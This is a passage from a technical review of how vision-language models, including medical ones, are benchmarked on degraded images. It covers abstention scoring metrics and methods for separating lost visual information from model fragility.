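| Dataset and corruption | Boundary level | Still answered | Answered correctly | Constant guess |
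|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS, noise | 4 | 64.8% | 27.0% | 25% |
| APTOS, blur | 7 | 16.0% | 7.4% | 25% |
| HAM10000, noise | 3 | 100% | 36.4% | 18.5% |
| HAM10000, blur | 5 | 100% | 35.0% | 18.5% |
| VQA-RAD, noise | 8 | 84.4% | 67.2% | 50% |
| VQA-RAD, blur | 7 | 86.7% | 67.2% | 50% |

The share of correct answers can exceed that of a constant guess because the boundary is based only on confident correct answers. MedGemma was often unsure by this point, and confident wrong answers made up only 1% to 17% of the sample. But its uncertainty did not reliably signal its errors. On skin images blurred from the boundary level to the heaviest level, 78.5% of its wrong answers were confident.

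### What the boundary measures

Hao and Floresca say that the boundary describes the model's behaviour and "does not show that visual evidence has disappeared". Their skin results support this. The prompt is the same for every skin image, so a model that used no information from the image would be expected to score at most 18.5%. MedGemma scored 36.4% at the boundary under noise, so the noisy images still contained useful evidence. Its 100% answering rate there therefore doesn't mean all its answers were unsupported.

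Some VQA-RAD answers can be guessed from the question text alone. With a black image, MedGemma still answered 63.3% of questions correctly, nearly as many as at the boundary. The test included only questions that it had answered correctly, which probably favoured those it could guess from the text. A no-image baseline would be a better reference here than a constant guess, but Hao and Floresca also tried a reference of 63%, and it moved the boundary by at most one level.

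The choice of reference matters much more on APTOS. The 25% figure comes from the balanced sample, but the most common grade accounts for 67.8% of the full set of usable questions. Using 67.8% as the reference moves the blur boundary from level 7 to level 5 and raises the answering rate from 16.0% to 71.9%. The low end of the "16% to 100%" range depends on how the researchers balanced the sample.

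Whether a model declines also depends on the order of the answer options. With a black image, MedGemma declined all 256 retina questions when "I don't know" was the last option, but none when it was first or in the middle. If MedGemma had declined because the evidence was missing, it would have done so in every order.

Hao and Floresca also trained probes on MedGemma's internal activations to predict whether it would answer or decline at the boundary. They left out HAM10000, where MedGemma always answered. The probes scored between 0.895 and 0.994, where 0.5 is chance. Scores were already 0.713 to 0.825 with activations from the clean image, so part of the tendency to decline was present before any damage. Like the probes that predict misread text, these can't detect whether the evidence is missing.

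Directly removing the evidence gives a clearer test. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes a test that covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. An earlier MedGemma model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases when asked for one directly. When prompted to describe the image first, it declined to answer in 72%. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a blank picture replaced the medical image in 60 questions from an Italian state medical exam. The model remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined in only 4 to 6. Some of its answers may have been reasonable, since the written case history can be enough for a diagnosis.

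### Severities set by radiologists

For *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists decided how much damage was acceptable for each of 18 kinds of degradation. They looked at a continuous range of strengths and marked one point where the diagnostic features are intact (level 1) and another where diagnosis is "challenging yet feasible" (level 2). They then reviewed every degraded image with its question and removed about 8.3% of the pairs, including those where the necessary features were lost or the text alone gave the answer.

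The benchmark has 24,894 questions across seven kinds of medical image. Liu and colleagues tested 40 models, including these:

| Model | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.0% | 58.9% | 52.5% |
| MedGemma 4B | 58.5% | 58.1% | 53.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe a "catastrophic collapse" beyond level 1, which is too strong, since the 40 models lost between 3 and 9 points from clean images to level 2. But the human review makes these losses better evidence of model fragility than most losses reported in this field. The "motion" category, for example, was the second most harmful, though 91% of it is rotation, which removes very little information.

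The radiologists were instructed to discard a level 2 image if "no discernible diagnostic content remains", but an image can keep some diagnostic content and still lose the one detail its question needs. Liu and colleagues also don't report how accurately the radiologists answered the questions from the degraded images, or how often they agreed. A reading test like WildDoc's would show how many of the questions could still be answered.

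MedQ-Deg can't show whether models decline when they should, because its prompt requires a single letter and a reply without one counts as wrong. If a reply isn't a single letter, the scoring program takes the first capital letter it finds. Applied literally, this rule would record "Cannot tell" as option C.

Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how consistent the answers were. Confidence exceeded accuracy for every model, and the gap grew with severity. Some of the pairs the radiologists discarded would make a good test of abstention, since experts have already judged that the image no longer supports an answer.

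### Vaguer answers instead of refusals

A model can also respond to a worse image by giving a less specific answer. In addition to their counting questions, Borszukovszki and colleagues asked three older models 65 questions about everyday photographs and had them state their confidence. Two of their examples show how the answers changed:

| Severity | Claude 3 Opus under blur: where was this photo taken? | GPT-4V under noise: what is on the sheep? |
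|---|---|---|
| 0 | Togetsukyo Bridge, Kyoto (90%) | Ear tag (95%) |
| 1 | Kyoto, Japan (80%) | Ear tag (100%) |
| 2 | Kyoto, Japan (75%) | Nothing unusual (95%) |
| 3 | Kyoto, Japan (70%) | Nothing unusual (100%) |
| 4 | Lake Como, Italy (75%) | A blue blanket or cover (90%) |
| 5 | Lake (60%) | Declined (30%) |

The first answers about the bridge are a sensible response to blur, because "Kyoto" is less precise than the bridge's name but correct, and the stated confidence falls. "Lake Como" is wrong, yet Claude gave it a higher confidence than its last correct answer. GPT-4V gave wrong answers with at least 90% confidence at three severities before it declined to answer.

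The models' stated confidence was usually higher than their accuracy, and the gap tended to widen as the corruption became more severe. GPT-4V refused hard questions most often and had the smallest gap. However, Borszukovszki and colleagues leave refusals out of the accuracy figures, so a model that refuses its hardest questions looks more accurate. They acknowledge that questions about some of the most distorted images had become impossible to answer, but they do not identify which images.

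A model that also has text to rely on may switch to it when the image is degraded, as with the charts paired with conflicting reports. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) found in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* that blurring scanned documents with σ = 2 was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B's average preference from the image's answer to the text's.

### How to score "I don't know"

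Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about corrupted images, each with four options. People can still answer 60 of them, and the other 40 are now unanswerable. Four models respond as follows:

| Model | Answerable: right / wrong / declined | Unanswerable: right by luck / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 48 / 12 / 0 | 10 / 30 / 0 |
| Careful | 45 / 9 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 36 |
| Overcautious | 24 / 3 / 33 | 0 / 0 / 40 |
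| Always declines | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 0 / 40 |

Plain accuracy gives credit only for matching the answers carried over from the original images, so declining can never score higher than guessing. The model that guesses scores highest, at 58%, and 10 of those percentage points come from lucky guesses.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, use a score called decision utility, which gives one point for a right answer and one for a justified refusal. They also report effective reliability, an older score that gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *Dr. No* (2026), which presents a method for improving abstention, takes the share of answerable questions that a model gets right and the share of unanswerable ones that it declines, and combines them in a harmonic mean:

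$$\mathrm{HM}=\frac{2\,A_{\text{ans}}\,A_{\text{unans}}}{A_{\text{ans}}+A_{\text{unans}}}$$

The four models score:

| Model | Plain accuracy | Decision utility | Effective reliability | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 58% | 58% | 16% | 0% |
| Careful | 46% | 82% | 34% | 82% |
| Overcautious | 24% | 64% | 21% | 57% |
| Always declines | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The careful model ranks first on all three scores that account for abstention, and the model that guesses drops from first place to third or joint last.

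Effective reliability is the only one of the three that doesn't require people to judge which questions are answerable, as VizWiz's workers did. It also treats a wrong answer as worse than a refusal, whereas decision utility gives both a wrong diagnosis and an unnecessary refusal zero. The penalty can be larger if mistakes are more dangerous. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. Declining earns 0, so the model should answer only when

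$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalties of 10 and 100, which raise the threshold to about 91% and 99%.

Measuring accuracy alone can also miss damage to a model's ability to decline. Zhang and colleagues studied a correction method that subtracts the model's predictions for a noisy copy of an image from its predictions for the original. The noise makes the model more likely to decline, so the subtraction lowers the chance of declining and can turn justified refusals into wrong answers.

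### Refusing questions that have an answer

An overcautious model can look good if a benchmark contains many unanswerable questions. In the example, it beats the guesser on decision utility by 64% to 58%. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and both models behaved the same way, the overcautious model would score 46% and the guesser about 75%. The harmonic mean would not change, because it combines separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

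*MARO* (2026), a text-only study of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows a similar effect. One system refused all 10 unanswerable questions in each run, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Two rival systems scored about 0.10 higher on the answerable questions and slightly lower on the full 100, but all these differences were within the margin of error.

Pairing each solvable question with an unsolvable version makes it harder for a model to gain by always answering or always declining. *Dr. No* reports "dual accuracy", a metric from an existing benchmark that gives a model credit only if it answers the solvable version and declines the unsolvable one. Such pairs are easy to make with synthetic corruption. In the bus example, the model would have to read "38" from the clean photograph and decline when the number is illegible.

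Evaluators must also decide what counts as declining. A third system in *MARO* usually replied that it lacked the answer, then offered related information. It appears cautious or overconfident depending on whether evaluators count such replies as refusals or answers. "Lake" raises a similar problem for photographs.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than the scoring rule it states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) examines prompts that offer *t* points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. For the open language models tested, adding an instruction on how to abstain raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% when *t* was 0.75. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Evaluators who test models on corrupted images should therefore use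 the same prompt with the clean images, to check that a model declines because of the image and not the instruction.

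## Separating lost information from model fragility

To divide a fall in score between lost information and model fragility, an evaluator needs a clean version of each item and a judgement of whether the corrupted version still determines the answer. The main benchmarks differ in both:

| Benchmark | Unit judged | Who judges whether it is still valid | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | Box | Nobody | Same photograph |
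| Foggy Cityscapes | Pixel | Nobody | Same photograph |
| ACDC | Pixel | Annotators, before and after seeing a clear photograph | Same place, different traffic |
| VizWiz | Question | Ten online workers | None |
| WildDoc | Question | Inspectors, plus a reading test | Original scan |
| CHART NOISe (Shin and colleagues) | Question | Nobody | Same chart |
| CHAOS | Severity level | 42 participants, on one chart per kind of damage | Same chart |
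| CrowdCC | Head | Researchers, in a review of training images | Same photograph |
| VLM-RobustBench (Saxena and colleagues) | Question | Nobody | Same image |
| MedQ-Deg | Question | Three radiologists | Same image |
| Medical boundary test (Hao and Floresca) | Question | Nobody; the boundary comes from the model's own answers | Same image |

Synthetically corrupted images have clean originals to compare against, but most benchmarks that use them have no human judgements. ACDC and VizWiz have human judgements but no exact clean counterparts. WildDoc and MedQ-Deg have both, though only WildDoc tested how accurately people could answer.

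### What processing cannot add

Let *y* be the right answer, *x* the corrupted image and *z* any processed version of *x*, such as a sharpened copy or the features inside a network. A basic result of information theory, the data processing inequality, is

$$I(x,y)\ \ge\ I(z,y)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Sharpening, denoising or encoding an image therefore can't add information about the answer. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy with two classes. If a classifier already makes the best possible use of its input, processing that input can't lower its error rate.

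Real classifiers are not optimal, so processing an image first can still help them. Suppose a noisy crop of 1,000 pixels shows a route number that is equally likely to be 38 or 33. The two numbers differ by 20 grey levels in each of four pixels, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 levels. In the model that Turgeman and Tirer analyse, the lowest possible error rate is 2.3%. A classifier that must learn both patterns from 100 noisy examples of each has an error rate of about 9.2%. First reducing the 1,000 pixel values to 100 combinations that preserve the difference between the two numbers lowers this to about 3.0%. The reduction adds no information, but it removes noise that the classifier would otherwise have learned as part of the pattern.

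If the noise is three times as strong, even the best possible classifier is wrong 25% of the time. The image still provides evidence for one answer, but the evidence is not conclusive. Information loss is therefore a matter of degree, and an evaluator has to choose how much information an image can lose and still count as valid.

People can also miss evidence that an image contains. In *Forensic License Plate Recognition with Compression-Informed Transformers*, Moussa, Maier and colleagues (2022) trained a network on licence plates from heavily compressed images, some of them illegible, and gave it the compression level as an extra input. They report improving recognition of the most degraded images by up to 8.9 percentage points, so some of those images probably still contained usable evidence.

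### Blur, rounding and noise

Information is completely lost when different scenes produce the same degraded image. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no method can then tell from the image which scene produced it. A method that picks one must rely on outside knowledge. Eightfold downscaling causes this kind of loss because many different blocks of 64 pixels have the same average.

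Gaussian blur without noise doesn't destroy information. It multiplies the contrast of each pattern in the image by a fixed factor, so dividing by that factor restores the original. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives the conditions for this recovery: the blur must be known, there must be no noise, and the blur must not suppress any pattern entirely.

In practice there is always some error, and the division magnifies it along with the pattern. For a digit 20 pixels tall and a pattern of 2 cycles over its height, the effect is:

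| Blur (σ, in pixels) | Contrast remaining | Multiplier needed to undo the blur | What an error of 0.1 grey levels becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 2.2 | 0.2 levels |
| 4 | 4% | 24 | 2.4 levels |
| 6 | 0.08% | 1,220 | 122 levels |

Saving a blurred photograph as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel by up to half a grey level. A program could still restore the digit fairly well after a blur of σ = 2, but at σ = 6 the restored pattern would be mostly magnified rounding error.

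Embree (2025), in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*, demonstrates this with one-dimensional images. Reversing the blur directly gave a bad reconstruction with 0.1% noise and a useless one with 1%. For a blurred barcode with no added noise, rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic produced values more than 100 times too large. Embree's remedy, regularization, limits the swings in the reconstruction and works much better, but it replaces the weakest patterns with an assumption about what images usually look like.

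### Dividing the fall by validity

Suppose somebody has sorted the items into valid ones, whose corrupted image still determines the answer, and invalid ones. Let *w* be the share of valid items, *a* the accuracy on clean images and *b* the accuracy on corrupted ones. Then

$$\text{fall}=w\,(a_{\text{valid}}-b_{\text{valid}})+(1-w)\,(a_{\text{invalid}}-b_{\text{invalid}})$$

The first term is the part due to fragility. The second comes from items that have lost their answer. For example:

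| Items | Share | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 70% | 90% | 80% | 7 points |
| Invalid | 30% | 90% | 25% | 19.5 points |
| All | 100% | 90% | 63.5% | 26.5 points |

Model fragility accounts for only 7 points of this 26.5-point fall. The best possible training could recover those 7 points, but a model could recover the other 19.5 only through lucky guesses.

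The second term also depends on how the model responds when the image no longer shows the answer. The 25% is what a model would score by guessing among four options. If it declined to answer every invalid item instead, the fall would grow to 34 points, even though the model would be no more fragile.

Each group needs its own clean accuracy because the items that a corruption destroys are often hard even in clean images. Dividing a detector's score by its AP ceiling is misleading for the same reason.

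The split between lost information and fragility depends most on how borderline items are judged. Suppose 70 of 100 items are judged valid, and a stricter judge moves ten hard-to-read ones into the invalid group. The model's score on those ten falls from 9 to 4 under corruption, so the fragility part shrinks from 7 points to 2, and the part from invalid items grows to 24.5. If a benchmark publishes the share of people who could answer each item, as suggested for VizWiz, readers can try different cut-offs.

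This division works for accuracy because accuracy is a simple average over items. AP and mean IoU are not simple averages over items, so a drop in either doesn't split into two parts that sum to the total. Evaluators can still score valid and invalid regions separately, for example by using ACDC's invalid masks.

### Comparing models with people

One way to judge validity is to test people on the same corrupted images. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* states that if people and networks do equally badly, the images may be inherently hard to recognize.

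Shen and colleagues turned this comparison into two scores. They measure visual change *v* from 0 (the original image) to 1 (all visual information distorted), using an image-quality metric called visual information fidelity. They then plot accuracy against *v* for people, *h*(*v*), and for a model, *m*(*v*). With [*x*]<sub>+</sub> again for the positive part of *x*, the human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) and the model robustness superiority index (MRSI) are

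$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1[h(v)-m(v)]_+\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}\qquad\quad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1[m(v)-h(v)]_+\,dv}{\int_0^1 m(v)\,dv}$$

HMRI is 1 if the model is never worse than people at any level of change. MRSI is above 0 if the model is better than people at some level. Suppose people score 90% over the first four-fifths of the range of change and 20% over the last fifth, while a model scores 70% and then 40%. HMRI is then 0.79 and MRSI is 0.06. The averages alone (76% for people and 64% for the model) would not show that the model does better on the most heavily changed images.

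When people and a model differ in accuracy on the same images, the images contain evidence that the less accurate one misses. The experiment found differences in both directions. Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 networks reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but three beat people once *v* exceeded 0.85. It would have been a mistake to treat those images as unrecognizable because people failed on them.

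The human scores are also lower than they could be. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, to make the comparison with networks fairer. Someone checking a benchmark's labels should get unlimited time and be able to zoom in, as VizWiz's workers could.

### Success by another model

If one model answers correctly from a corrupted image without guessing, the image must still contain the information needed, and another model's error on the same item is due to fragility. The best evidence is a count of items that the first model gets right from the corrupted image and the second gets right from the clean image but wrong from the corrupted one.

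Total scores provide a much weaker bound. Under the strongest shot noise on MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that Gemma lost 12.9 points and the Qwen models only 5.1. The Qwen models still answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but the other 15% could include every question that Gemma lost. The totals alone therefore can't show whether Gemma's loss came from missing information or fragility. Fragility is more likely, and publishing each model's answers would settle the question.

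An image may still contain the information a task needs even when many models fail on it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested 27 open models on pictures with growing numbers of objects, and all of them lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the rest, even with many objects. Someone who tested only the open models might have concluded that the objects were impossible to count.

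### Retraining on corrupted images

Retraining can show that a model was failing to use evidence in the corrupted images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes. When they left one of two kinds of noise out of the training, accuracy on that noise was only 11% to 14%, not far above the 6% expected from guessing. A network trained on that noise scored above 70% at the same strength, so at least 56 percentage points of the first network's errors were avoidable. The higher score is itself "a lower bound on the achievable performance", as Geirhos and colleagues write, because a better network might exceed it.

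The specialists also beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on. The earlier *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) found that networks tuned on distorted images came close to people at most distortion levels but remained worse at the strongest. Whether retraining brings networks up to human performance therefore depends on the networks, the images and the training method, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the evidence is missing from the image.

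Some of the gain from retraining on corrupted images may come from the extra training itself. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to a language model through a small trainable part they call the readout. They also added a module that tries to recover the clean image's features from those of the corrupted image. Training the readout further on both clean and corrupted images raised the score on corrupted images from 58.82 to 59.67. The same score rose to 59.35 with further training on clean images alone, which is more than 60% of the gain. An evaluator who retrains a model on corrupted images should therefore also train a version for the same amount on clean images only.

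### Restoration and outside knowledge

As with the repair tools for document photographs, restoring an image can make it harder to read. In *Beyond Readability* (Liu, 2026), a program tried to find the author's name on 5,000 book covers at seven resolutions. It succeeded on 51% of the 35,000 unrestored images, but on only 39% after one restoration network enlarged them and 38% after another did. Even at full resolution, restoration reduced the success rate from 99% to 91% and 89%. The program found the name on 224 images only after at least one of the networks had restored them, so the name must still have been recoverable from most of these, barring accidental matches.

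Zhu and colleagues had similar results. Across four models and nine benchmarks, retraining the readout on restored features beat retraining it on unrestored features in only 10 of 36 cases. Some of the other 26 differences are very small, and these results are weak evidence of how much information the corrupted images had lost.

Liu also had a vision-language model identify the book's title from the degraded cover, then used a program to look up the author in a catalogue. This found the right author for 5,158 of the 16,836 images on which the reading program had failed both with and without restoration. At the lowest resolution, the lookup succeeded on 17% of covers, compared with 3% for direct reading.

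Inferring a book's author from its title when the author's name is illegible doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the title is information about the author for anyone who knows which titles go with which authors. Whether information is "lost" therefore depends on what knowledge the observer may use. If the title is clear, an illegible name is still lost in a test of reading, but not in a test of identifying the author. Likewise, someone with a timetable might work out a bus's route from the street and the clock in the photograph, without reading the number.

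The lookup route failed on nearly half of the covers at full resolution, although the reading program could find the author's name on almost all of them. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the image has lost the information needed for the task.

### Correct answers without the evidence

All of these tests rely on correct answers, so lucky guesses can distort their results. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% on 960 questions without seeing the images, and between 57% and 94% with them. A model could therefore score 60% on corrupted images from that test by guessing alone.

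A no-image baseline, like the one used to calculate visual gain, catches guesses that need only the question. It misses guesses based on the rest of the picture. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked whether photographs contained certain objects, then removed the objects. With no image, all the models were close to chance. When a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" for 74% of the photographs, compared with 96% for the originals. (Blacking out only the object's own pixels gave 90%, but this leaves its outline visible.)

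A better baseline is therefore to cover only the evidence. For the bus, an evaluator could put a grey box over the route number and ask for the route. If a model answers correctly more often when the numbers are blurred than when they are covered, the blurred numbers must still contain some information.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that such controls matter. The study blurred images at seven increasing strengths, and many answers never changed, even when object outlines were indistinguishable. Correct answers that stayed the same may have depended on the question, the colours or the general scene, so they are poor evidence that fine detail survived.

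### Labelling a model's errors by cause

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tried to identify why a vision-language model gets a question wrong. Their questions ask for facts about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, so a model must both recognize the subject and know the fact. To limit guessing, they removed every question that any of their four models answered correctly when they replaced the image with a blank white canvas.

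In one test of recognition, a model passes if it answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the right subject and "no" when asked separately about each of three wrong ones. If it passes on the clean image, the test is repeated as the image is corrupted step by step with blur, noise, compression and downscaling. The first image on which the model fails is labelled a "visual-evidence failure".

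The label "visual-evidence failure" depends on the model as much as on the image. If one model stops recognizing a palace at step 3 and another at step 6, the image from step 3 is a visual-evidence failure only for the first model. The second model can still recognize the palace in that image, so the first model's error is fragility. Vo and colleagues state that their labels are specific to each model and shouldn't be treated as the true causes of errors.

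They also trained probes to tell visual-evidence failures from failures on subjects that the model doesn't recognize even in a clean image. The best kind of probe reached an average precision of 97%, where chance is 31%. But every image in the first group is corrupted and every image in the second is clean, so a probe could do well just by detecting corruption. A harder test would compare corrupted images that people or other models can still recognize with those that neither can.

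### Do the invalid items cancel out?

Benchmark makers could argue that invalid items don't matter for comparisons, because every model faces the same images. This is partly right. Suppose 70% of the items are valid, and two models do equally well on the invalid ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, both groups | 90% | 60% |
| Corrupted accuracy, valid items | 81% | 51% |
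| Corrupted accuracy, invalid items | 25% | 25% |
| Corrupted accuracy, all items | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Fall, valid items | 9 points | 9 points |
| Fall, all items | 25.8 points | 16.8 points |
| Share of clean score kept, valid items | 90% | 85% |
| Share of clean score kept, all items | 71% | 72% |

The argument holds for plain scores on corrupted images. Model A leads by 30 points on the valid items and by 21 points overall, so the invalid items shrink the gap but don't change the ranking.

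Comparisons of how far models' scores fall can be misleading if they include invalid items, whose corrupted images no longer show the detail the task requires. Models A and B both lose 9 points on the valid items, but A appears to lose 9 points more than B overall because it had answered more of the invalid items correctly when their images were clean.

Ratios can even reverse the ranking of A and B. A keeps a larger share of its clean score on the valid items, but B keeps a slightly larger share on all items. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, defines relative corruption error as a network's drop in accuracy under corruption divided by AlexNet's. With B in AlexNet's place, A scores 1.00 on the valid items and 1.54 on all items. The paper suggests that robustness itself declined from AlexNet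 to ResNet. Some of that apparent decline could instead come from corrupted images that no longer showed their class, since ResNet had recognized more of those images when they were clean.

Even plain scores can mislead if models also differ in accuracy on the invalid items. Suppose one model scores 80% on the valid items and 25% on the invalid ones, and another scores 75% and 40% because it guesses better from context. If 70% of the items are valid, the second model scores higher overall, 64.5% to 63.5%.

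Large differences of this kind are plausible, because models respond very differently to the same degraded images. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option and mixed each image with heavy noise. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of the questions and Gemma 3 12B for 78%, but Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5 never did. Nobody checked which of these questions people could still answer, so some of the refusals may have been unnecessary. But if the noise made any questions unanswerable, scoring them with labels inherited from the clean images would favour the models that kept guessing.

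A model's default guess can also affect its score. When Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-152 under strong noise, it classified almost every image as a bottle. Which class it defaulted to made little difference in their test because all 16 classes were equally common. In a test set where 30% of the images show dogs and 2% show bottles, a network that defaults to "dog" would score 28 percentage points higher on unrecognizable images than one that defaults to "bottle".

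The choice of ratio can also change rankings in real benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Saxena and colleagues ranked nine models by mean corruption error and by the share of the visual gain lost to corruption. InternVL3.5-8B ranked third by corruption error and eighth by share of gain lost, while Qwen3-VL-4B ranked sixth and first. Scoring every model only on the valid items would remove the distortion from invalid items, but the two measures could still rank models differently because they measure different things.
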